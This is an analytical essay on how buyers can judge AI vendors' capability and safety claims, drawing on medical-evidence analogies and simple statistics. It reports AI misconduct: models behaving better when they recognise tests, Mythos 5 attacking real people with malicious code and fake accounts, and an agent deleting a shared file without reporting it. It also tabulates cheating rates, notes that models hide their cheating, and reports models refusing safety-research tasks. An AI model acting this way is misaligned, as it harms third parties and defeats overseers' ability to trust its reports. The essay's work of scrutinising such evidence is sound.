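The United States appears to have no general federal law that entitles buyers to a vendor's test results, although some states and cities have their own rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report with each new model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The Act does not require developers to publish benchmark scores.

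New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower but more exact. An employer that uses software to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check it for bias and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the software selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. Because the law specifies the measure, an employer cannot substitute a flattering one, as some vendors did on the FactSheet. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest studying whether such specific rules lead to better disclosure than open questions. However, the duty falls on the employer, and the audit covers bias but not whether the software picks good employees.

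## Why safety claims are harder to judge from outside

Readers can check many capability claims against a results table, because they describe what a model has done. A safety claim, such as OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra is "aligned", describes something the model cannot or will not do. A company may claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. It may also claim that its safeguards will stop people from misusing the model, or that the model will not act against the wishes of its users or developers.

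One success is good evidence that a model can do something, as long as it did not cheat, but no single test can show that a model can't or won't do something. The evidence for a safety claim is a search that found nothing, and the reader has to judge how good the search was. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes one such search by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The researchers tested whether four models working as coding assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it, so the researchers learned less about those two than the number of tests suggests.

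### What a clean run of tests can rule out

Suppose a vendor sends its model 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A model that fails 1% of the time would therefore pass this test about one time in 20. By the usual convention, a reader can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, though it could be anywhere below that. At a 1% rate, 100,000 such requests would lead to about 1,000 failures.

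Statisticians use a shortcut for this called the rule of three. After *n* tests without a failure, the highest failure rate consistent with the results, at 95% confidence, is about 3 ÷ *n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) If none of 300 patients in a drug trial died, for example, the limit on the death rate is about 1%. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit is about 0.1%, or 100 failures in 100,000 uses. A vendor would need three million such tests to bring it down to one in a million.

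A reader can do this calculation in seconds if the vendor gives the number of tests. Without that number, "We found no harmful answers" could be based on 20 tests or 20,000.

The rule works only if the tests are a fair sample of the requests the model will receive. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to one test than to 300. People who want to misuse a model also look for requests testers did not think of, and the failure rate on those could be far above 1%.

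### Tests that would miss the problem

The rule of three also assumes that testers notice every failure. Safety tests, like mammograms, have a sensitivity, but usually nobody knows what it is.

In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous tendency. The vendor runs a test that never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing. How much the reader should lower that estimate depends on how likely the test was to catch the tendency if the model had it.

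| Chance that the test would catch the tendency | Chance that the model has it, after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 0% | 10% |

The calculations use Bayes' rule, as in the mammogram problem. The second row is (0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90). Researchers can measure a mammogram's sensitivity because many of the cancers it misses come to light later. AI researchers can plant a bad tendency in a model and count how often their tests catch it, but a planted tendency may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training.

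Testers can miss a dangerous ability if they don't draw out everything the model can do. A vendor that wants a high benchmark score has good reason to give its model the best tools and plenty of time. When the ability is dangerous, a low score is reassuring, so careless testing makes the product look safer. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on new software flaws roughly doubled without the limit on steps, so anyone who took the lower figure as a measure of the danger would have underestimated it by about half.

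The tasks can also be too easy. To show that a model lacks an ability, testers need tasks that it fails. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR would have needed more hard tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks at the frontier of a field. It based that judgement partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

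For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR added a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A buyer who sees an outside evaluator's name in a system card should check how much of the evidence came from the vendor.

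### Models that recognise a test

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was deliberately testing models with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. Some of the models had acted against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found that no harm had resulted.

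For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, AISI researchers replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A vendor that tested the model only by asking it about right and wrong would have got reassuring answers, even though the model attacked in the replayed scenario.

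Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate therefore does not show whether they were better behaved or better at recognising a test.

Suppose a model attacks in 20% of runs when it believes the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in three runs out of four, testers will record attacks in 5% of runs. Customers, whose work is real, would face attacks in 20% of runs. Testers could exclude runs in which the model mentions a test, but it may suspect one without saying so.

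METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the evidence that it was well behaved. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a related doubt about the alignment benchmarks that companies report, writing that it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to do well on those benchmarks.

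A company can interpret even a clear failure favourably. After Claude models broke into real systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were best explained by a misconfigured test and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic later walked the letter back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has agreed that the company could have handled it better.

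### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers the company's models as of 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Outsiders could not have tested Model 2 even if they had known what to look for.

Anthropic's rating of "low" depends on several arguments. It argues that the misalignment it already knows about would do little harm. It also argues that severe, general misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, a review of how it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. Finally, it argues that if it were wrong, its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. These include controls that block some actions and software that reviews what models have done inside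 the company. For misalignment that is both general and unnoticed, however, Anthropic calls prevention only "somewhat likely".

The four grounds are not fully independent. If the newest models behave well in tests because they recognise that they are being tested, earlier models may have done the same. In that case, both Anthropic's past experience and its latest test results would be too reassuring.

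In METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' still-limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

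The reason a model is judged safe matters as much as the judgment itself. If a model is safe because its training worked, its successor may be safe for the same reason, but if it is safe because it isn't yet capable enough to do serious harm, each more capable successor needs a new assessment. Anthropic had already released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 when METR's review appeared on 20 October. A buyer who remembered only that METR had agreed with "low" would not have known whether the reason for that rating still applied to the newer models.

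The public had only a redacted version of Anthropic's report. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes long commentaries on nearly every document of this kind and is about as practised a reader of them as any member of the public. After reading the 186-page public version, he was moderately reassured in his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, presuming that the company had not silently left out the worst. He could see that parts were missing, but nobody outside the company could see that some of the missing examples counted against the monitoring. Better appraisal skills would not have revealed this, just as they would not have helped doctors who read only the published antidepressant trials.

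Despite the missing examples, METR still agreed that the risk was low. METR described its review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic did not veto or redact the review, and METR made only small changes in response to the company's comments.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A careful reader of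 the report could have been right to find it unconvincing and still wrong to think the risk was higher than Anthropic claimed.

By November METR had much more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned little about why. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore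 know how much they are missing, unlike readers of an ordinary system card.

### What a reporting standard can add

Companies could publish much more about their safety tests without revealing anything dangerous. In August 2025 Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of models' dangerous abilities. They wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, campaign groups and AI companies. The standard first covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons and includes a three-page template.

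A company that follows STREAM explains which threat a test relates to and gives a sample question. It describes how it scored the answers, which version of the model it tested and how it tried to draw out the model's full ability. It reports how uncertain the scores are and how well people do on the same test. It states what results would have changed its conclusion.

Most of this concerns whether the test could have found the danger. Suppose a company reports that its model scored 40% on a test of laboratory knowledge and concludes that the model is safe. An outsider can't interpret that score without knowing how specialists do on the same test. If they score 35%, the company's conclusion looks wrong. If the company tested a version of the model that refuses questions about dangerous germs, a low score would reflect the refusals more than what the model knows. A university biologist could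 catch either fault without special access if the report followed the standard.

STREAM would have helped less with the argument METR reviewed in October. That argument concerned what models would choose to do, and much of its evidence was about Anthropic's internal monitoring. Cotra thinks that methods for measuring such risks are too immature for anyone to talk confidently about verifying them, and that companies do not yet make standard claims that outsiders could check. A reporting standard also relies on the company to describe its own tests accurately.

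### Comparing models on an outsider's tests

Users can judge safety claims more easily when a third party runs the same test on many models. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan promises to publish every result, which would prevent the selective reporting that makes vendors' own figures hard to trust. It keeps most of the test questions private so that they don't end up in models' training data, but this also means outsiders cannot inspect them.

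One of the benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The benchmark runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings, with five repeats of each variant. The rates below come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch.

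| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A buyer can see without statistics that Gemini 3.8 Flash is a risky choice for unsupervised work. It almost matched GPT-6 Astra on the DeepSWE coding test, so a firm that compared only coding scores could easily have picked it. A developer's name is also a poor guide, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8% in the table.

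Small gaps mean much less. The difference between 0.8% and 1.1% probably amounts to a few runs. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in all of them. A firm could work around the first model's one known weakness but would have to supervise the second everywhere, so it should look for the results by scenario.

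AISI has also measured cheating and got a different ranking. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of its capability tests, where it can make a model seem able to do a task that it only found a way around. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the rates for five models, each run 475 times on hacking tasks. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

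Because the number of runs is known, a reader can calculate the margin of error on the difference between two models' rates. GPT-5.4's rate is 6.3 points above Mythos Preview's, with a margin of 4.0, so the gap is probably real. Its lead of 1.5 points over GPT-5.6 Sol has a margin of 4.3 and could be due to chance. Anthropic's models cheated least in AISI's tests, while OpenAI's cheated least in Gray Swan's. The two organisations tested different models on different tasks, and AISI counted attempts to cheat, such as searching the internet for the answer or attacking computers outside the exercise. The test closest to a buyer's own work is the most useful one for that buyer.

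AISI also found that models did not always report cheating when asked, and that reading their written reasoning did not catch every case. Its staff check the runs by hand before publishing a capability result. A firm running its own trial of an agent would have to look at what the agent did, because the agent's account may omit the cheating.

Gray Swan's misuse figures are easy to misread because they give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt (a request worded to get around a model's safeguards) will get help with chemical weapons. A determined person will try more than once, and if each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would grow quickly with the number of attempts.

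| Model | One attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 95% |

Real attempts are not independent. The later columns would be too high if a model blocks the same trick every time, and too low if an attacker learns from each refusal. The calculation also ignores that a company can suspend an account after a few suspicious requests. On these figures, Astra resists a single attempt about four times as well as Neon, which is a good reason to prefer it for a public chatbot. But the figures are not evidence that Astra's safeguards will hold against someone who keeps trying.

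## Independent evaluators, simpler summaries, own tests and AI assistants

A buyer who consults a tracker like Gray Swan's relies on someone else's appraisal, as most doctors do. Barton (2001), in *Having the evidence in your hand is just a start*, agreed with Guyatt that doctors were too busy to find and judge every study themselves. Barton edited *Clinical Evidence*, a collection of summaries, so he had a product to recommend, but doctors' reliance on other people's appraisals supports his view.

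### Evidence that specialists have appraised

*Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* reports that 57% of 450 clinicians at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, preferred summaries and 13% preferred original research. At a Dutch hospital, 70 clinicians looked up answers to questions about patients over 18 months. They used UpToDate, a commercial collection of summaries, 78% of the time and PubMed, a database of research papers, the rest of the time. They spent less than five minutes on a question on average.

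Summaries are faster but cover less. *To Compare PubMed Clinical Queries and UpToDate in Teaching Information Mastery* describes an experiment in which people who began with summaries answered 64% of questions from them and another 23% from a research database. People who began with the database answered 80% of questions from it. But those who began with summaries answered 55% of their questions within five minutes, compared with 26% for those who began with the database.

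Doctors who use summaries depend on the people who write them. Online medical textbooks often contain topics that nobody has updated recently, because finding and judging new research is slow and expensive (*How Current Are Leading Evidence-Based Medical Textbooks?*). *Type of Evidence Behind Point-of-Care Clinical Information Products* notes that publishers do not always make clear what evidence a summary rests on. Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026) add in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* that drug companies fund many of the professional organisations and committees that write treatment guidelines.

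Summaries can also leave out important doubts raised in the full appraisal. The FDA's reviewers write assessments of each new drug that are often hundreds of pages long. The manufacturer then drafts the label for doctors, and the FDA approves it. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which the labels of new cancer drugs mentioned fewer than half of the uncertainties that the FDA's reviewers had considered important.

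AI has no equivalent of Cochrane, but several organisations do part of its work.

| Organisation | Who pays | Access to models | What a buyer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | British taxpayers | Released models, and some unreleased ones by agreement with developers | How models behave in tests of hacking, sabotage and cheating |
| METR | Mainly donors; developers have supplied free model access and computing credits | Released models, plus private information on terms set with the developer | How hard a software task a model can manage; reviews of some risk reports |
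| Epoch AI | Mainly grants, plus commissioned work | Mostly released models | Benchmark scores, and faults in the benchmarks |
| Artificial Analysis | Businesses that buy its research and private testing, AI companies among them | Mostly released models | Quality, speed and price of many models side by side |

Each of these funding sources has drawbacks. AISI answers to a government that also wants AI investment, and METR depends on developers' goodwill for access to private information. Epoch AI's best-known difficulty involved FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems on which OpenAI later reported Astra's scores. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record score of about 25%. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open with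 the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

Epoch also supplied the correction when it tested the public release of o3 in April 2025 and reported a score of about 10%. The two scores came from different versions of the model, run with different amounts of computing on different sets of problems. OpenAI's number was therefore not necessarily false, but customers could buy only the version Epoch tested.

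The larger gap is that no organisation in the table assesses whether an AI product is better than the existing alternatives and worth its price. In several countries, public bodies must advise health services on these questions for new drugs. A hospital can learn from the organisations in the table whether one model writes better code or cheats less often than another, but not whether either will summarise a patient's notes safely enough to justify the cost.

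### The drug facts box

Another approach is to give the public the appraised figures in a form they can read. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two American doctors, designed a one-page table that compares the benefits and harms for people who took a prescription drug with those for people who did not. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) gives an example of what the table would replace, an advertisement stating that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half". The risk over four years was 2.8% without the drug and 1.5% with it, or 13 fewer strokes for every 1,000 people.

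Schwartz and Woloshin tested the facts box in a nationally representative randomised trial. The 231 participants saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, either with facts boxes or in the standard form, which relied on slogans such as "Just one and heartburn's done" (quoted in Wiencke, *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*). Of the people who saw the boxes, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of the others. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on that 37-point difference is about 12 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

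Two later trials, with 2,944 people each, compared versions of the box. In one, some versions briefly explained that a drug which lowers cholesterol may not prevent heart attacks. With the explanation, 71% of people chose a drug shown to reduce heart attacks over one shown only to lower cholesterol, compared with 59% without it. A similar note about the uncertain safety of new drugs raised the share who chose an older, equally effective drug from 34% to 53%. Both lessons apply to AI. A model with a high benchmark score may not do useful work well, and people have had little time to find the faults in a newly released model.

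The other trial compared ways of writing the numbers. Percentages alone worked as well as percentages with counts, and sometimes better. Natural frequencies helped in the mammogram problem because a doctor has to combine three figures, which is easier with counts, whereas someone reading a facts box only has to compare two figures in the same row.

Schwartz and Woloshin invented the box and owned shares in Informulary, a company they had founded. There is less independent evidence. According to *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension*, the writers of a guideline on health information found only two trials comparing fact boxes with other formats. Both favoured the boxes, but the writers thought the trials were too small to support a clear recommendation. A randomised survey, *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects*,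 compared the standard leaflet with a facts box, a facts box with reading instructions, and a text with numbers.

The box has not been adopted despite the evidence for it. In 2013 the FDA wanted another three to five years to decide. In 2026 Wang and colleagues, including Woloshin, were still arguing for it, and the guides that American pharmacies hand to patients still did not state how well the drugs work.

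An AI facts box would face a harder problem, because Schwartz and Woloshin took most of their figures from the FDA's reviews of all the main trials. No regulator holds such a file on a general-purpose AI model. Vendors' tables also lack the comparison that makes the box useful. They compare one model with another, while the box compares a drug with going without it. For an AI tool that drafts letters to patients, the rows might look like this, with invented figures:

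| For every 1,000 letters | Staff alone | Staff with the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Letters with a serious error | 20 | 26 |
| Staff time | 200 hours | 120 hours |

A manager with no statistical training could see from this table that the tool saves 80 hours and adds six serious errors. To fill in the table, somebody would have to run a trial with staff, as drug companies do with patients.

### Cards for AI systems

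Researchers have also tried shorter formats for AI documents, but the tests of these are fewer and weaker. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a single card covering an AI system's benefits, risks, safeguards and data use with a full report containing the same content. The 235 participants, all in the United States, were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. The study used two invented supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. Each person read a card about one system and a report about the other, and after each wrote an email arguing for or against the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

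| Participants | Email score, report | Email score, card | Time, report | Time, card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

Members of the public who had the card wrote better emails than compliance experts who had the report, so the format mattered more than the reader's job. But emails earned marks for covering risks, benefits and safeguards, which the card sets out under separate headings, so someone could have scored well by copying the headings in order. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone reached the right decision, because the systems were invented and either recommendation could earn full marks.

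Some participants distrusted the card because it was short. One developer wrote, "I can't help but think there may be something missing". That would be a sensible worry about real products. Bogucka and colleagues filled in both documents themselves, but the vendors who completed the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet often left out their test results.

*Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) reports a smaller study that measured only people's preferences. Practitioners compared original model cards with restructured ones for three kinds of language model, and chose the restructured version as quicker to understand in 93.5% of judgements (confidence interval 84.6% to 97.5%). The width of that interval is consistent with 62 judgements, which would mean only about 20 participants if each made three. The paper describes the result as preliminary, and people can prefer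 a document without understanding it any better.

The Evaluation Cards website, which Reuel and colleagues built for their audit of published scores, shows the same records in two forms. Its research mode lists the missing settings and the differences between setups. Its summary mode, the default, turns them into sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also gives a short note on each benchmark, covering what the test measures, its main caveat and whom it is for.

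Reuel and colleagues based the two modes on interviews with 12 engineers, evaluators and policy staff. All the policy staff wanted clear conclusions, because people in their field have little time to piece together technical details. One of them said the cards were better than every other way of reviewing results, and another called the time saved "huge". The researchers had consulted these people on the design, and nobody had yet tested systematically whether readers draw better conclusions from the cards.

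The group behind the site, EvalEval Coalition, also publishes guides. Its *Evaluation Cards for Journalists* contains a three-minute check of a vendor's claim that its model leads on a benchmark. The reader looks up the model and checks whether the score came from its developer or an outsider, how much of the record is fully documented, and whether the rival's score used the same setup. A buyer could do this without knowing statistics. The group's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* states that the site does not rank models, certify them as safe or replace an audit.

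One piece of advice in the guides goes too far. The coalition recommends treating an undisclosed detail as a claim the company deliberately did not make. A journalist who followed this advice could accuse a company of hiding a setting that it had published in its system card but that was missing from the coalition's records. Readers should check the original document before drawing that conclusion.

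### Trying the model on one's own cases

A buyer can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the model on its own work. Suppose a vendor claims that its model sorts customers' complaints correctly 90% of the time. The buyer takes 30 old complaints whose correct category it already knows, and the model gets 24 right, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval is:

0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.80 ± 0.14

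That is a range of 66% to 94%, which includes the vendor's 90%. More exact methods put the range a few points lower, but it still includes 90%. This gives the buyer reason to doubt the claim but doesn't disprove it. With 100 complaints and the same 80%, the range would narrow to 72% to 88%, which excludes 90%.

| Complaints tested | Sorted correctly | 95% interval | Chance of doing this badly if the true rate were 90% | Time to check, at 10 minutes each |
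|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 66% to 94% | 7% | 5 hours |
| 100 | 80 | 72% to 88% | 0.2% | 17 hours |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% | Practically zero | 67 hours |

About 60 complaints would be enough to cast serious doubt on the claim, so a small firm could do the test in a couple of days. It would need far more complaints to detect a smaller gap, such as 88% against 90%.

A result of 80% on 100 complaints would not prove that the vendor lied. The vendor may have tested easier complaints, written better instructions for the model or run it at a higher effort setting. The buyer could ask about all three and repeat the test. If the score stayed at 80%, the buyer would do better to plan with that figure than with the vendor's.

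The result depends heavily on which cases the buyer chooses. Staff asked to suggest examples tend to remember the odd ones, so a random sample of last year's complaints is better. If the buyer rewrites the instructions until the model does well on the same 100 complaints, the score will be inflated, much as a vendor's is when it publishes the best of ten variants. The buyer should therefore keep some complaints back for a final test.

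The buyer may also want to compare two models on the same complaints. Suppose the models disagree on six of the 30, and model A is right on five of those. Two equally good models would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time, so the buyer may as well choose the cheaper one or test more cases.

Small trials are weakest at finding rare, serious mistakes. If a model never sends a safety complaint to the wrong department in 30 tries, then by the rule of three, its failure rate could still be about 10%. After 100 tries without a mistake, the limit is about 3%. At that rate, a firm that receives 10,000 safety complaints a year would misdirect about 300 of them. The firm would still need staff to look at them, at least until the model had a much longer record.

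Many buyers skip the counting and let staff try the product for a week, but staff impressions can be badly wrong. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers took 19% longer with the tools, yet estimated afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. Newer tools may well save developers time, but this error is a reason to time the work.

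Style also misleads people. Visitors to Arena tend to vote for longer answers and for answers with headings, lists and bold type. The site's organisers developed a version of the ratings that corrects for length and formatting, which changes some models' rankings. An office that chooses a model by asking staff which answers they like may end up with the one whose answers look best.

A buyer can protect itself by writing down the correct answer, or a short list of what a good answer must contain, before anyone sees the model's output. Someone else can then remove the model's name and shuffle the answers. Bogucka and colleagues marked their emails this way, and their two markers agreed 85% of the time before they discussed the rest. If a firm's two markers agree much less often, the firm probably hasn't decided what it wants from the model.

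### Asking an AI assistant

The cheapest help with a 200-page system card is another AI model. Yun and colleagues tested whether 22 language models can appraise evidence, using the 30 cancer abstracts that Boutron and colleagues had used to test clinicians. Each abstract had a version with spin and a plain version. They asked each model to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

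Spin raised the models' ratings by 3.38 points on average, nearly five times its effect on the human experts. All 22 models, including those trained specially on medical texts, were more susceptible to it than the experts. Yet many of the same models could recognise spin when asked to look for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, classified 97% of the abstracts correctly. The average was 67%, and guessing would have given 50%.

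Yun and colleagues then tried changing the instructions.

| Who rated the treatment | Extra points for the version with spin |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.71 |
| Models, asked only for a rating | 3.38 |
| Models, given their own earlier verdict on whether the abstract had spin | 2.59 |
| Models, given the correct verdict | 1.94 |
| Models, told to check for spin and then give a rating | 1.14 |

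Telling the model to look for spin before rating the treatment removed about two-thirds of the effect and takes one extra sentence. The comparison with people is a little unfair, since nobody had told the experts to look for spin. Some of the models' shift was also reasonable, because the plain versions stated outright that the treatment had not worked and sometimes included results that the other versions left out.

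The benefit was less dependable on a second set of 150 abstracts from other fields of medicine. Spin raised the models' ratings by 1.99 points. Giving the models their own verdict made no difference (2.00), while giving them the correct one reduced the effect to 1.05. Checking first helped somewhat, but less than it had with the cancer trials. GPT-4o wrote the plain versions in this set and may not have removed all the spin, so the measured effect may be too small.

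A chatbot's simple summary may keep a study's spin but leave out the clues that would help readers notice it. Yun and colleagues had the models rewrite the cancer abstracts for a ten-year-old, then had three models rate the treatments from these summaries. Treatments still scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had spin. No human read the summaries, and the models that rated the treatments are swayed by spin, so the effect on a patient could be smaller.

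These models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current ones, which are far more capable. Getting better at spotting spin might not solve the problem by itself, since even the models that were best at it in 2024 rated the treatments too generously.

Models may be better suited to narrow tasks than to overall judgements. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, had small open models decide whether an outcome a trial reported matched the primary outcome it had promised. This helps to detect outcome switching, in which researchers quietly replace a disappointing main result with a better one. Three models voting together were right on 90% of 2,496 pairs of outcomes.

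That 90% needs the same scrutiny as a vendor's figure. About 79% of the pairs did not match, so a program that always answered "no match" would have scored 79%. The three models correctly flagged about 93% of the mismatches, but they also flagged about 21% of the pairs that did match. If only one reported outcome in ten were switched in ordinary papers, then out of 1,000 outcomes the models would flag 93 of the 100 switched ones and about 186 of the 900 others. Only a third of those 279 flags would be correct, though checking them would still take much less work than checking all 1,000 outcomes.

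The models' explanations need checking too. Ajdovec and colleagues judged more than half of them valuable, but about one in ten contained invented material. They worked in 2024 and 2025 with models small enough to run on a single graphics card, so a buyer using a current assistant should get better results.

Buyers could give an assistant similar tasks with a launch post. It could match every claim in the headline to the table row that supports it, list the effort setting for each score, or find the passages in the system card that mention a fallback model. The buyer can check each answer against the original in about a minute. If the buyer asks whether the product is good, there is no passage to check the answer against, and the vendor's wording may have influenced it.

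Many of the best assistants also come from the companies whose claims the buyer wants to check. Asking models from two rival companies takes little effort, and the buyer can then read the passages on which they disagree. Agreement is more reassuring when models tend to make different mistakes. They did in the matching task, where a vote among three did slightly better than any one of them. But when Yun and colleagues asked 22 models for an opinion of a treatment, all of them erred in the same direction, so a vote would have repeated the error.

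## Whether users' scrutiny changes purchases and vendors' conduct

A buyer who doubts a vendor's claim can choose another product, ask for better evidence, warn other buyers or complain to the authorities. If few buyers do any of these things, vendors have little reason to be careful, even if people learn to read the vendors' documents well.

### What buyers do with benchmark scores

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they used benchmarks at work. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three on policy. All of them used scores to compare models, but they gave more weight to bad scores than to good ones. A low score could rule a model out, and one engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project. A high score was rarely decisive, and one software developer had never seen anyone decide whether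 to launch a product because of a benchmark. Giving more weight to low scores is sensible when reading a vendor's own figures, since a vendor has no reason to understate its model's score.

The product and policy staff complained that benchmark tasks were too unlike their own work. One engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but of little use for judging which of two people is healthier. Several interviewees had built tests from their own cases, and one company checked its models' answers by hand. Researchers were easier to satisfy, partly because beating a benchmark helped them publish.

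Scores did affect what developers released. One interviewee said a colleague worked late nights when a new model did worse than expected and the team tried to substitute another version before the launch.

The interviews took place in September 2024, and Hardy and colleagues found many of the participants through professional contacts. A newer survey found similar results. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (*From Feelings to Metrics*, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, of whom 82% had tried models on their own prompts or tasks and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its scores suggested. But the researchers recruited through social media, nearly all the volunteers had technical backgrounds, and people who enjoy testing models are more likely to answer a survey about it.

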